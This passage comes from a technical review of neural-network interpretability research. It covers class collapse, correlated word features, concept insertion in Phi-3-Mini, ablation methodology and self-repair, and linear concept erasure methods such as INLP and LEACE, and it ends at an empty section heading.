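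To find out how much of the finer distinction remained, Yang and colleagues projected the activations within each coarse class into two dimensions and used a standard clustering algorithm to split them into two groups. A linear classifier trained on the network's activations, with these groups as labels, reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test, about as good as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. However, they had to specify the number of original classes, and they matched the groups to class names in whichever way gave the best score.

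Both findings can hold because researchers measure collapse by comparing the spread of activations within classes to the spread between them. Suppose two coarse classes lie 1 unit apart, and one of them contains two finer classes only 0.02 apart. If individual images scatter around the center of their finer class with a standard deviation of 0.002, the variance within the coarse class is about 0.0001, compared with 0.25 between the coarse classes. By this measure, the coarse class has practically collapsed. But a threshold halfway between the two finer classes would be five standard deviations from the center of each, so it would almost never misclassify an image. In Yang and colleagues' networks, the distinction between finer classes was still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

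Airplanes and dogs look very different, though, and the results were mixed when Yang and colleagues used the official coarse labels of CIFAR-100, which group similar things. The network separated bicycles and motorcycles from buses, pickup trucks and trains, but it mixed up bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters. It separated the finer classes much better when they were grouped at random.

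*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. It analyses a network whose inputs contain some features common to a whole class and others specific to a subclass. When the network is trained on coarse labels, its detectors for the common features grow much faster, and by the end of training it can hardly detect the specific ones. Yang and colleagues proved almost the opposite for a simple network, which keeps two groups of inputs apart even though they have the same label. But the centres of their groups are at right angles, so the groups have no feature in common.

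These results are consistent with each other if merging depends on whether the finer classes share something that is enough to identify the label. A network has to detect airplanes and dogs separately to recognise "airplane or dog", so traces of the difference reach the last layer. For bicycles and motorcycles, detecting wheels and handlebars might be enough. If so, merging is most likely in natural categories, because their members resemble each other.

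The architecture and training method matter too. Yang and colleagues found the finer clusters in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older design. *Neural Collapse by Design* notes that standard training does not enforce collapse in practice. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a model that learned to match images of organisms with their taxonomic names. Differences among individuals of the same species remained, in directions at right angles to those that separate species. The paper attributes this to the use of taxonomic names as targets, since the names reflect how species are related.

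In the airplane and dog experiment, the network gave the same output for both but still encoded the difference between them at its last layer, although the output did not depend on it. With crabs and lobsters, the network seems to have merged two concepts that people can easily tell apart, and its score on the coarse labels did not reveal this.

### Words that help to reconstruct one another

Words in ordinary text are strongly correlated. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) kept the toy model of Elhage and colleagues in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, but replaced its random features with 10,000 frequent words from Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as "the" and "of". Each input represents a passage of 20 lines or paragraphs and has one entry per word, which is 1 if the word occurs in the passage and 0 if it does not. The network must reconstruct this input from a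 much smaller layer, for example one with 800 dimensions.

Its output for word i is

ReLU(|wᵢ|²·fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)·fⱼ + bᵢ)

where fᵢ is the word's entry, wᵢ is its direction and the sum runs over all the other words. The first term is the word's own signal and the sum is interference, which is only noise when features are independent. If related words have similar directions, it can provide evidence instead.

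When "Christmas" is the only word in the input, the network's output for it is about 0.2 instead of 1. Words such as "December" and "Day" raise this output when they occur in the same passage. If they occur without "Christmas", the negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false positive. In 81% of the validation passages that contained "Christmas", the surrounding words improved its reconstruction. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members depend on context even more. Their R² is close to zero when each word occurs alone, but above 0.5 in real passages.

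This network represents "Beatles" moderately well, judging by its average error on Wikipedia. But it seems to have learned something closer to "this passage is about the Beatles", and would probably miss the word in a passage about something else. A test set drawn from the same articles would contain few such passages, so these misses would barely affect the score.

Using context also lets a network have smaller weights. A network that filters out interference needs a direction of length about 1 for each word it represents, so its squared weights add up to roughly the number of words, whereas with shared directions they need only add up to the number of dimensions. Prieto and colleagues argue that small layers and weight decay therefore favour shared directions. In their experiments, words clustered by meaning most clearly under those two conditions.

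Features can share directions without merging, although the correlated pairs in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks did merge. The months, for example, form a ring because January occurs more often with February and December than with August. No two of their directions are at right angles, yet a linear decoder recovers the months with an R² of 0.98.

Many rarer words are harder to recover. With 800 dimensions and a threshold of 0.5, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear decoder could recover 522 words, the most frequent ones, from shared directions, while 4,073 needed a non-linear decoder. More than half of the vocabulary fell in neither group. Even words with an R² below 0.3 clustered by meaning. In a network with 200 dimensions, terms from medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed separate groups, although the network reconstructed many of them poorly. A researcher who mapped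 these directions would find recognisable concepts, but the network's output often did not show which of the words in a group had occurred.

### Features that fade when training moves on

A network can also lose a feature it has already learned. In *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on a series of tasks, each with its own set of artificial features. The layer they studied had fewer dimensions than each task had features. To limit forgetting, they mixed some examples from earlier tasks into the training for each new one.

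During training, the researchers gave the network signals made from one feature at a time and recorded the activations as a vector. They treated the vector's length as the feature's strength, and measured the feature's overlap by how far the vectors of all other features extended along its vector's direction. They then fitted an equation that uses a feature's strength, its overlap and the time since it first appeared to predict how fast its strength changes. Weak features with a lot of overlap shrank fastest, while strong features mostly kept their strength even when they overlapped with many others.

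Lampinen and colleagues found that networks represent rare and difficult features weakly, so networks might lose those features first. Wasilewski and colleagues did not test this, because all their features were equally common. They also acknowledge that they measured the length of a feature's vector, not the network's accuracy. The low-variance feature in Lampinen and colleagues' network suggests that a feature can shrink without harming performance. The coefficients of the fitted equation varied between runs, but the signs of the main effects were stable.

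### Moving concepts into sixteen dimensions

In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) inserted features into an already trained language model, Phi-3-Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters and 32 layers. Each layer reads and updates a list of 3,072 numbers for every token. Ye and Cui reserved 16 positions in this list for five concepts (dogs, cats, animals, food and programming), with one to four positions for each. A concept's positions were supposed to hold a fixed positive value when the model's answer required knowledge of that concept, and zero otherwise.

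They trained the model on about 100 million tokens of text written by other language models. Each text came with labels for the concepts it drew on, even if it never named them. An answer about the world's most popular pet, for instance, counted as "dogs". In the first stage, Ye and Cui inserted the correct values into the 16 positions themselves, at every layer, so that the model could learn to use them. In the second stage they stopped doing so and minimised

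L = L_text + λ·L_position

where L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next token and L_position is the average squared difference between the model's own values in the 16 positions and the correct ones. They raised λ gradually. After training, the model filled in the positions reliably from the fifth layer onwards.

The model had plenty of room in the other 3,056 dimensions to keep representing dogs and cats as before. Ye and Cui trained linear probes on the tenth layer to see whether it did.

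| Concept | Fall in points | Original model, all 3,072 dimensions | Retrained model, without the 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 18.1 | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| Dogs | 10.3 | 70.2% | 59.9% |
| Animals | 9.8 | 82.0% | 72.2% |
| Food | 9.4 | 84.0% | 74.6% |
| Programming | 4.3 | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Finance (control) | 1.6 | 87.0% | 85.4% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 10.4 points for the five concepts, compared with 1.6 points for finance, which had no reserved positions. How much of the probe's advantage over guessing was lost depends on the score guessing would give. If half the test texts involved cats, guessing would score 50%, and the probe's advantage would have fallen from 27.8 points to 9.7. Under the same assumption for programming, the probe would have kept about nine tenths of its advantage.

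The model still represented dogs and cats in the 16 reserved positions, which the second set of probes did not cover, so it lost only duplicate copies of these concepts. Ye and Cui call the comparison deliberately unfair for this reason. It was meant to test whether the old copies survived, and it cannot show whether the model as a whole represents dogs better or worse than before. A probe on all 3,072 dimensions of the retrained model would have tested that, but they do not report one. They also do not report a model trained on the same texts without reserved positions. The finance control rules out a general decline, but not an effect of training on so much text about these five topics in particular. Since the probes were linear, some of the missing information may survive in a form they cannot detect.

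Ye and Cui attribute the erosion to efficiency. Once a concept is reliably available in one place, a second copy takes up space that the model could use for something else. Their perplexity results on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, give this some support. Perplexity rose from 11.04 to 11.16 (about 1%) with 16 reserved dimensions, to 12.04 with 64, and to 12.22 with 128. So reserving more space does make the model worse at predicting text, although part of the rise may come from retraining on synthetic text. Perplexity on general articles would also hardly change if the model had become slightly worse at writing about cats.

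The first stage of training could also explain why the model came to depend on the positions. The inserted values indicated which topics the answer would need, possibly before the text had made that clear. That information would help the model predict the next token, so training would favor using the positions whether or not space was limited.

To show that the model uses these positions, Ye and Cui forced their values on or off while it was writing. With "animals" on and "dogs" off, the model wrote about an owl and a squirrel when asked for a funny story. With "animals" off and "food" on, it changed the subject to cooking when asked for its favourite animal. These examples show that the positions can control what the model writes about, but the paper prints only six forced completions, for two prompts, and gives no success rate, so it doesn't show how reliable this control is.

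If the result holds up, a network's redundancy can change during training. Deleting one copy of a concept might do little harm at one point and much more later, after the other copies have faded.

### From planted features to natural ones

Experiments with planted features show that a network can depend on a feature it represents only weakly, and can fail to use a feature that predicts the label perfectly. Researchers could not show either as cleanly with natural data. They can also use known features to check interpretability tools, and Prieto and colleagues propose their word data as a test for SAEs.

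These experiments do not establish how often the same effects occur in networks trained on natural data. The results change with the architecture, as they did for shape in ResNets and for the finer classes in VGG, so a bias found in one small network may not appear in a large language model. Most of the planted features were also independent of one another or equally common, whereas natural features are correlated and differ in frequency.

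A more basic difficulty is that the experimenter supplies the concepts. When Hermann and Lampinen probe for colour, they can learn whether a network represents colour, but not whether it represents something nobody has named. Prieto and colleagues describe two networks that developed features that were not in their inputs. One learned to give the compass direction of one American city from another, and the other learned to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The networks received each city or number as an arbitrary label, but the first came to represent cities by coordinates and the second to represent numbers by sines and cosines.

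When Prieto and colleagues kept only the directions for these features and blanked out over 90% of the dimensions, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 93.2% on the map and from 100% to 94.0% on the sums. The loss changed much more, rising about fivefold on the map and from 0.0001 to 0.165 on the sums. When they removed only those directions, accuracy fell to 22% on the map and 3% on the sums. Most people would recognise map coordinates as a concept, but few would think of using sines and cosines to add whole numbers. A researcher who probed only for the numbers themselves would have missed the features that the network needed for the sums.

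## Removing units and latents from trained networks

Prieto and colleagues knew which directions to remove because they had worked out how their small network calculated its sums. In a large network trained on photographs or text, researchers instead remove a part they can identify, such as a unit or an SAE latent, and measure the effect.

### The procedure

An ablation experiment has four steps:

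1. Run the network on a set of inputs and record its outputs.
2. Choose a component and a value to put in place of its activation.
3. Run the network on the same inputs with that value in place, so that all later layers compute from the altered activations.
4. Compare the two sets of outputs.

The weights of the other components stay as they were, since nobody retrains the network.

A unit's activation is one number, so replacing it is simple. A latent belongs to the SAE rather than to the network, and there are two common ways to remove one. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) subtracts the latent's contribution from the network's activations. If h is the activations, z is the latent's strength and d is its direction, the network continues from h − z·d. This preserves whatever the SAE failed to capture. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound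 Sparse Autoencoders*, replace h with the SAE's reconstruction, computed without the latent. The reconstruction is imperfect, so it makes the model worse even when no latent is missing. They therefore compare the result with the same model running on the complete reconstruction, because a comparison with the original model would attribute the SAE's errors to the latent's removal.

The measured effect of a removal also depends on the metric. Accuracy changes only if the removal changes the network's top answer. Suppose a model choosing between two answers gives the right one a probability of 90%, and a removal lowers this to 60%. Accuracy stays the same, but the loss on that question rises by about 0.4 nats. Comparing the whole output distribution is more sensitive than either, because it also detects probability moving from one wrong answer to another.

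### Zero, the mean, or a value from another input

The simplest way to remove a component is to set its activation to zero, but some components are almost never at zero, so later layers may receive an input unlike any that occurred in training. Replacing the activation with its average keeps the usual level and removes the variation between inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's activation on a different input. This value is realistic, but it carries information about the other input, and the results depend on which input is chosen.

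Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on one scale. They gave language models pairs of statements that differ in a single detail, one true and one false, and asked for a verdict on each. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. The midpoint, 2, carries no information about which statement the model is reading. The dose for a replacement value v is

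λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the midpoint and Δ is the neuron's value on the other statement minus its value on the current one. For the true statement, the normal value of 3 has a dose of +1, the midpoint has a dose of 0, and the value on the false statement has a dose of −1.

For the true statement, setting this neuron to zero gives a dose of −2. This does far more than remove the signal, because it moves the neuron twice as far from the midpoint as a real false statement would. For the false statement, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the correct signal. If the two activations had been 2.1 and 1.9, the doses would have been −20 and +20. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, though not for every pair, and the dose in resample ablation depends on the input that supplies the value. With any of these three methods, an experimenter who thinks they have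 deleted the neuron's information may have done something quite different.

The value that replaces a removed component's output can also change which components look important. Delisle and Tan ranked the latents of an SAE on GPT-2, an early language model, by the damage from setting each to zero. Only 5.5% of the top 50 had a close match in an SAE trained from a different random start. They then repeated the ranking, but left inactive latents alone and replaced each positive value with another positive value of the same latent, and 83% of the new top 50 had a match.

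### Whether selective units matter more

Early ablation studies of image classifiers examined units that respond mainly to one class, since these look most like concepts. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos and colleagues compared each unit's selectivity with the rise in loss when they removed it. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Nearly all of this correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. They concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance and might even be harmful.

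Zhou and colleagues replied in the study that found the AlexNet bed unit. They found that a unit's selectivity predicted reasonably well how much removing it would hurt individual classes. The two findings are compatible because Morcos and colleagues measured the network's overall loss.

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) review this work and note that removing a unit sometimes harms performance on a class other than the one the unit responds to. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes experiments in which Amjad and colleagues reproduced the result of Morcos and colleagues for single units, but found that selectivity appeared to be mildly beneficial when they removed increasing numbers of units together.

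Leavitt and Morcos also pointed out that removing units cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective ones, so they added a penalty on selectivity to the training loss. They found that networks can perform well without selectivity, and that learning it sometimes made performance worse. However, a network with unselective units can still encode every class by spreading the information over many units. The experiment therefore shows only that networks can do without individual units that look like concepts, not that they can do without the concepts.

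*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class-selective units appear during the first few passes through the training data, and that removing them then reduces accuracy more than removing them later, possibly because the network later develops other ways to reach the same answers. If so, removing them late would understate how much they contributed to learning.

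### Removing latents one at a time

More recent studies remove SAE latents because these may correspond to features better than units do. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) selected eight latents in an aircraft classifier. Suppressing a latent only where it was most active in the image had almost no effect. Suppressing it across the whole image had a slightly larger effect, but no prediction changed for any of the eight. Blurring the image had a much larger effect. The latents seem to mark parts of the image that the classifier relies on, with its evidence about those parts spread over many latents and positions.

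In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested nearly every latent in a dictionary for one layer of Geneformer, a model trained on the gene activity of about 100 million individual cells. Kendiukhov zeroed 4,065 latents, one at a time, and looked for changes of at least half a standard deviation in the latents of three later layers. Each removal changed 343 later latents on average; 72 removals changed more than 1,000, and only eight changed none.

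By this test, Geneformer uses nearly all of these latents, but the test doesn't show whether it needs them, because Kendiukhov measured changes inside the model and not how well it performed a task. Matching a known biological pathway did not make a latent more influential either. Eight of the 20 latents with the most connections (40%) matched none, compared with 46% of all the latents tested.

Removing a unit or latent might do little harm if others duplicate it. In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) studied networks that classify graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms and bonds. Many neurons detected things that people can describe, such as carbon rings. Some of these neurons contributed little to the prediction, and others largely duplicated one another. Xuanyuan and colleagues suggested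 that removing such neurons might preserve performance, but they did not test this.

### Two detectors joined by "or"

An example shows how duplication affects an ablation experiment. Suppose a network detects whether a photograph contains a dog, and half of the test photographs do. It has two detectors, A and B, which both switch on for every dog and stay off otherwise. The network outputs "dog" if either detector is on.

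| Removed | Accuracy on dogs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| A | 100% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 100% |
| A and B | 0% | 50% |

If a network's task depends on whether a dog is present, and the network has two dog detectors that can each do the job alone, removing one won't change performance, but removing both will reduce it to chance. With three such detectors, even removing two would have no effect. So when removing one component has no effect, the network may still need the information that component carries. To show that the network can do without that information, an experimenter would have to remove every component that carries it and find that performance doesn't drop.

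A measure more sensitive than accuracy, such as loss, sometimes helps. Suppose the network instead computes a score of 4A + 4B − 2 and converts it to a probability with the logistic function. For a photograph of a dog, the probability of "dog" is 99.8% with both detectors, 88% with one and 12% with neither. Removing one detector still doesn't change accuracy, but it raises the loss on dogs by 0.12 nats. Removing both raises it by 2.12 nats, more than eight times the sum of the two single effects.

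If the network instead required both detectors to be on, removing either one would cause the full loss in performance and removing both would cause no further loss, so the joint effect would be half the sum of the single effects. A joint effect larger than the sum suggests that the components are spare copies, while a smaller one suggests that they depend on each other or that removing them damages the same thing.

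Testing every combination is seldom practical. Removing 4,065 latents one at a time took Kendiukhov 17.7 hours on one computer. Testing all of the roughly 8.3 million pairs of those latents at the same rate would take about four years.

### What joint removals have found

Kendiukhov did test removing some latents together, first 20 pairs in an earlier study and then eight triples, mostly of latents linked to the same biological process. The effect of removing a pair was typically 74% of the sum of the effects of removing each latent alone. For triples from the same process, it was 59%. So if each removal alone had an effect of 1, removing two latents would have an effect of about 1.5, and removing three from the same process about 1.8.

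These figures do not fit Kendiukhov's interpretation of massive redundancy. Spare copies would give a ratio above 1, as the two dog detectors do, but only 7 of the 5,000 later effects examined for the triples exceeded the sum of the single effects. Steps that need several features at once would produce ratios below 1, so the figures also do not support Kendiukhov's conclusion that the model contains no such steps. The triples combined latents from an early, a middle and a later layer, so some of these latents may have been links in the same chain, where removing the first would already have disabled the others.

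Other studies have found large losses when many latents are removed at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) selected sets of latents that seemed to help a language model pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Removing each set at the last token of the prompt lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type, by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. The selected sets did more damage than expected from a control that removed equally large sets of other latents that were active about as often and as strongly.

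*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a probe that predicts the action in a video from an SAE's latents. With a standard SAE, zeroing the 50 latents the probe weighted most heavily lowered its accuracy from 19.1% to 16.3%, while zeroing 50 random latents had no effect. In one SAE variant, zeroing the top 500 lowered accuracy from 19.3% to 8.5%. These results show what the probe relied on, but the video network itself might have relied on something else.

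Delisle and Tan provide the most instructive comparison of single and joint removals. In many language models, early layers write extremely large values at a few tokens. These values depend little on the text and serve to attract attention from later layers. As a result, most of the variation in the activations lies along one direction (99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters). SAEs tend to rebuild this direction from many latents that each point only partly along it.

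Delisle and Tan removed the 50 most damaging latents in Qwen-2.5-7B, first one at a time and then all together. They also did this with only the part of each latent along the dominant direction, and again with only the rest. The figures below are increases in loss, in nats per token.

| Removed from each latent | Sum of the 50 single effects | All 50 together |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 5.504 | 5.652 |
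| Only the part along the dominant direction | 0.276 | 4.433 |
| Only the other part | 5.072 | 1.982 |

A rise of 5.652 nats multiplies perplexity by about 285, so the model has practically stopped working. In the first row, the single effects add up to almost exactly the joint effect, but only because two large discrepancies happen to offset each other, so the match is not evidence that the latents are independent.

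Along the dominant direction, the latents behave like the "or" example. Removing one latent barely raises the loss because the other 49 still supply nearly all of the signal. Removing all 50 eliminates the signal, and the loss rises 16 times as much as we would expect from the effects of removing them one at a time.

The remaining parts of the latents have the opposite effect, because they largely cancel. Suppose two latents contribute (1, 5) and (1, −5) to a pair of activations, which sum to (2, 0). Removing both causes a squared error of 4, but removing only one causes a squared error of 26, because nothing cancels the other's 5 or −5. A latent can therefore look very important only because the SAE happened to split a simple signal into parts that largely cancel. This seems to explain much of the damage in GPT-2, where removing one latent could raise perplexity by 17%.

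The cost of a joint removal also differs widely between models. Delisle and Tan removed groups of latents that they had chosen for their alignment with the dominant direction:

| Model | Latents removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 141 | 7.719 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 935 | 2.626 |
| GPT-2 | 455 | 2.385 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 585 | 0.977 |

In GPT-2, removing all 455 did about half as much damage as the 50 most damaging single removals added together, which came to 4.834 nats. In Qwen, the signal whose removal did the most damage carries little information about the text. A feature can evidently be needed without encoding anything a reader would call a concept.

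### How later layers compensate

Both dog detectors are active before any removal. In language models, removing a component can also change what the remaining components do, which researchers call self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family responds to losing the output of a layer. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured two effects on the top answer's logit, the score the model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit. The total effect is how far the logit falls when they remove the layer's output and let all later layers respond.

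Removing a layer should also disrupt the layers after it, so McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. They found two causes:

- Another attention layer contributed more. Attention layers move information between tokens, and when the researchers removed the one at layer 18, the one at layer 20 increased its contribution.
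- Late MLP layers, which process each token separately, normally push the leading answer down. After the removal, they pushed it down less.

In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer adds 2 to the right answer's logit, removing it lowers that logit by only about 0.6. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training. Dropout had been an earlier explanation for why models learn to compensate.

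McGrath and colleagues warn that removing a more important component may be less likely to cause visible damage. They also leave open whether the later layers restore the missing features or only the logit. This matters for claims about concepts because a model might still answer "baseball" after losing some of its information about Wagner, and a test that checks only the answer would not detect the loss.

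Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), extended the work to individual attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, and to ordinary training text. They found self-repair in many later layers of several models, but it was incomplete and varied a lot between heads. A small number of MLP neurons accounted for much of the reduced erasure. Another part of the self-repair came from normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size and can make the remaining components count for more when one is removed.

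Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like repair involves no reaction. Suppose one neuron adds 4 to the margin between "true" and "false", and a later neuron always subtracts a quarter of what the first one adds. The margin is 3. Neutralising the first neuron leaves the later one with nothing to subtract, so the margin falls by 3 instead of 4. An observer who knew only about the first neuron would think that something had compensated for the missing 1. Ahmad and colleagues call the later neuron a counterweight.

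To test this, they varied the dose in four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the true-or-false signal. A component that switches on only in an emergency should stay flat and then jump as the dose falls. Instead, the contributions of most later components changed roughly along a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the first neuron and γ is the strength of the link between the two. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable link, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two others with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. The evidence comes from a single task, however, and from components that Ahmad and colleagues had selected because their output weights favoured or suppressed words about truth and falsity.

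Removing a counterweight after neutralising the first neuron does no further harm, whereas removing a backup does, because only the backup holds a spare copy of the information. But some replacement values can make a counterweight look like a backup. If the experimenter replaces the first neuron's value with its value from the false statement, that neuron contributes −4 and the counterweight contributes +1. The counterweight now pushes towards the right answer, so removing it lowers the margin further.

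### Searching for backups

One way to find backups is to remove the main components and see which others become important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried this in GPT-2 small on a well-studied task. Given a sentence about Mary and John in which John hands over a drink, the model has to predict that Mary receives it. Earlier research had identified the heads that normally supply the name and their backups. With the main heads removed, the method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the study instead removed random heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure was 43%.

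The method works only if the experimenter already knows which components to remove first. Adding four unrelated heads to the correct set lowered the score from 94% to 74%. The method may also pick up counterweights. When Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads from the same task, all seven that followed their straight-line rule were counterweights.

Some searches find no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the connections that four models use to represent animacy, the difference between living and non-living things. In each model, the study found the smallest set of connections that reproduced the model's behaviour to a chosen standard, removed it, and repeated the search on what was left. The second search found almost nothing that could reproduce the behaviour. This is better evidence that a model depends on particular components than a single removal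 would be. The study notes, however, that the search could have missed a backup that is spread over a very large number of connections or appears only with different data.

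## Erasing a named concept

In concept erasure, the experimenter picks a concept, such as the difference between nouns and verbs, removes from a layer's activations whatever predicts it, and checks whether the network gets worse at its task. Researchers searching for backups instead started with components and tried to establish what information those components carried. In principle, erasure removes every copy of the concept at that layer at once, however many units or latents carried it.

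### Finding and removing the directions

The experimenter needs activations with labels, for example those for 100,000 words, each marked as a noun or a verb. Linear erasure then has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label. Its weights form a direction, w.
2. Project that direction out by replacing each list of activations h with h − (w·h / w·w)·w. The result has no extent along w and is unchanged in every direction at right angles to it.
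3. Train a new classifier on the result. If it still does better than always guessing the most common label, go back to step 2 with the new direction.

This loop is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It can take many rounds because the best direction for detecting a concept may not be the direction in which the concept changes the activations.

Suppose a layer has two units, a and b. For every word, b = n, where n is a property unrelated to whether the word is a noun or a verb. Across words, n follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 4. The other unit is a = n + 1 for nouns and a = n − 1 for verbs. A classifier that computes a − b gets 1 for every noun and −1 for every verb. Projecting out that direction leaves both units at (a + b)/2, which is n + ½ for nouns and n − ½ for verbs. A new classifier is still right about 60% of the time, so INLP runs again and removes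 the only direction left, which erases n along with the distinction between nouns and verbs.

Mean projection instead removes the direction that separates the average noun from the average verb. The averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so this method erases unit a and leaves n intact in unit b.

*LEACE* (2023) introduces a third method, least-squares concept erasure. The method rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, projects out the directions that correlate with the label, and reverses the rescaling. In the example, it subtracts a − b from unit a, which leaves n in both units, as if the network had never added the concept.

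| Method | What remains in the two units | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0 and 0 | 9 |
| Mean projection | 0 and n | 5 |
| LEACE | n and n | 1 |

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes another method, RLACE, which trains a linear predictor to recover the concept while training a projection of limited rank to prevent this.

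### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average activations. The "if" half holds because a linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score for the class's average activations. With a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, spreading scores around their average never lowers the average loss. So the classifier's loss is at least as high as it would be if every example were replaced by its class's average. When those averages are equal, the replaced examples all get the same score, which amounts to a constant guess. The paper also proves that, of all edits that use a fixed linear map and a constant to make the class averages equal, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the activations.

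The guarantee covers convex losses but not accuracy. Suppose that after erasure the value along some direction is 0 for every noun, while for verbs it is 1 three quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both classes average 0. A cut-off at 0.5 still classifies every noun and three quarters of the verbs correctly, although training with cross-entropy would not find it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the similar point that equal averages don't stop a linear score from ranking one class above the other. In the example above, a random verb outscores a random noun 75% of the time.

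Non-linear traces can survive too. Suppose the value along a direction is 0 for nouns and either −1 or 1, equally often, for verbs. The averages are equal, but the absolute value identifies every verb. Two ReLUs can compute the absolute value, so a later layer could recover the concept completely. *LEACE* argues that non-linear erasure may be unnecessary, because networks can usefully be described as encoding features in linear subspaces. It also introduces concept scrubbing, which applies the method to every layer in turn, so that a layer that rebuilds the concept cannot simply pass it on.

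### Removing grammar from BERT

The best-known erasure experiment is *Amnesic Probing*, in which Elazar and colleagues applied INLP to BERT, an early language model trained to fill in hidden words. They removed six properties from its final activations, one at a time: each word's grammatical role in the sentence (its dependency label), its part of speech in fine and in coarse categories, whether it belongs to a name, whether it starts a phrase, and whether it ends one. BERT then predicted the word from what was left.

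In one version of the test, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and it was right 94% of the time before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Fine word classes | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
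| Coarse word classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Names | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Phrase starts | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| Phrase ends | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Removing random directions controls for the damage that any removal does. For the first four properties, removing the property did more harm than removing the same number of random directions. A second control gave BERT back the correct labels as extra inputs and retrained its output step. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse word classes but reached only 73.8% for dependency labels, so INLP had removed other information along with those labels.

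Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that is encoded but not needed. A probe could read phrase starts from the activations with 85% accuracy, yet removing this information improved word prediction very slightly. Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier layer may already have finished using it.

The results were mostly similar when the word was hidden from BERT. Accuracy started at about 57%. Removing coarse word classes lowered it by 24 points, compared with 2 for removing random directions, and removing phrase starts lowered it by less than 1. For dependency labels, INLP removed so many directions that accuracy fell to 4.7% with either targeted or random removal, which makes that comparison useless.

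As with the bed unit, the damage was very uneven, which the average doesn't show. Erasing coarse word classes cut BERT's accuracy on hidden conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT predicted "rotate" where it had previously predicted "and", and "final" where it had predicted "a".

*Amnesic Probing* concludes that a probe's accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance to the task. In the table's figures, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss in word accuracy is about −0.09. This is weak evidence, because with only six properties a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The result also depends on how the probe is scored. Always answering "not a name" is right 86% of the time, so a probe with 93.5% accuracy on names beats guessing by only about 7.5 points. Scoring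 each probe by its advantage over guessing raises the correlation to 0.77.

The properties are also hard to rank because the losses follow exactly the same order as the number of directions removed. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that these differences make it hard to say which property matters most. Regardless of the ranking, the phrase-boundary result shows that a property can be easy to read and unnecessary at the same layer.

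### A repeat with more precise tools

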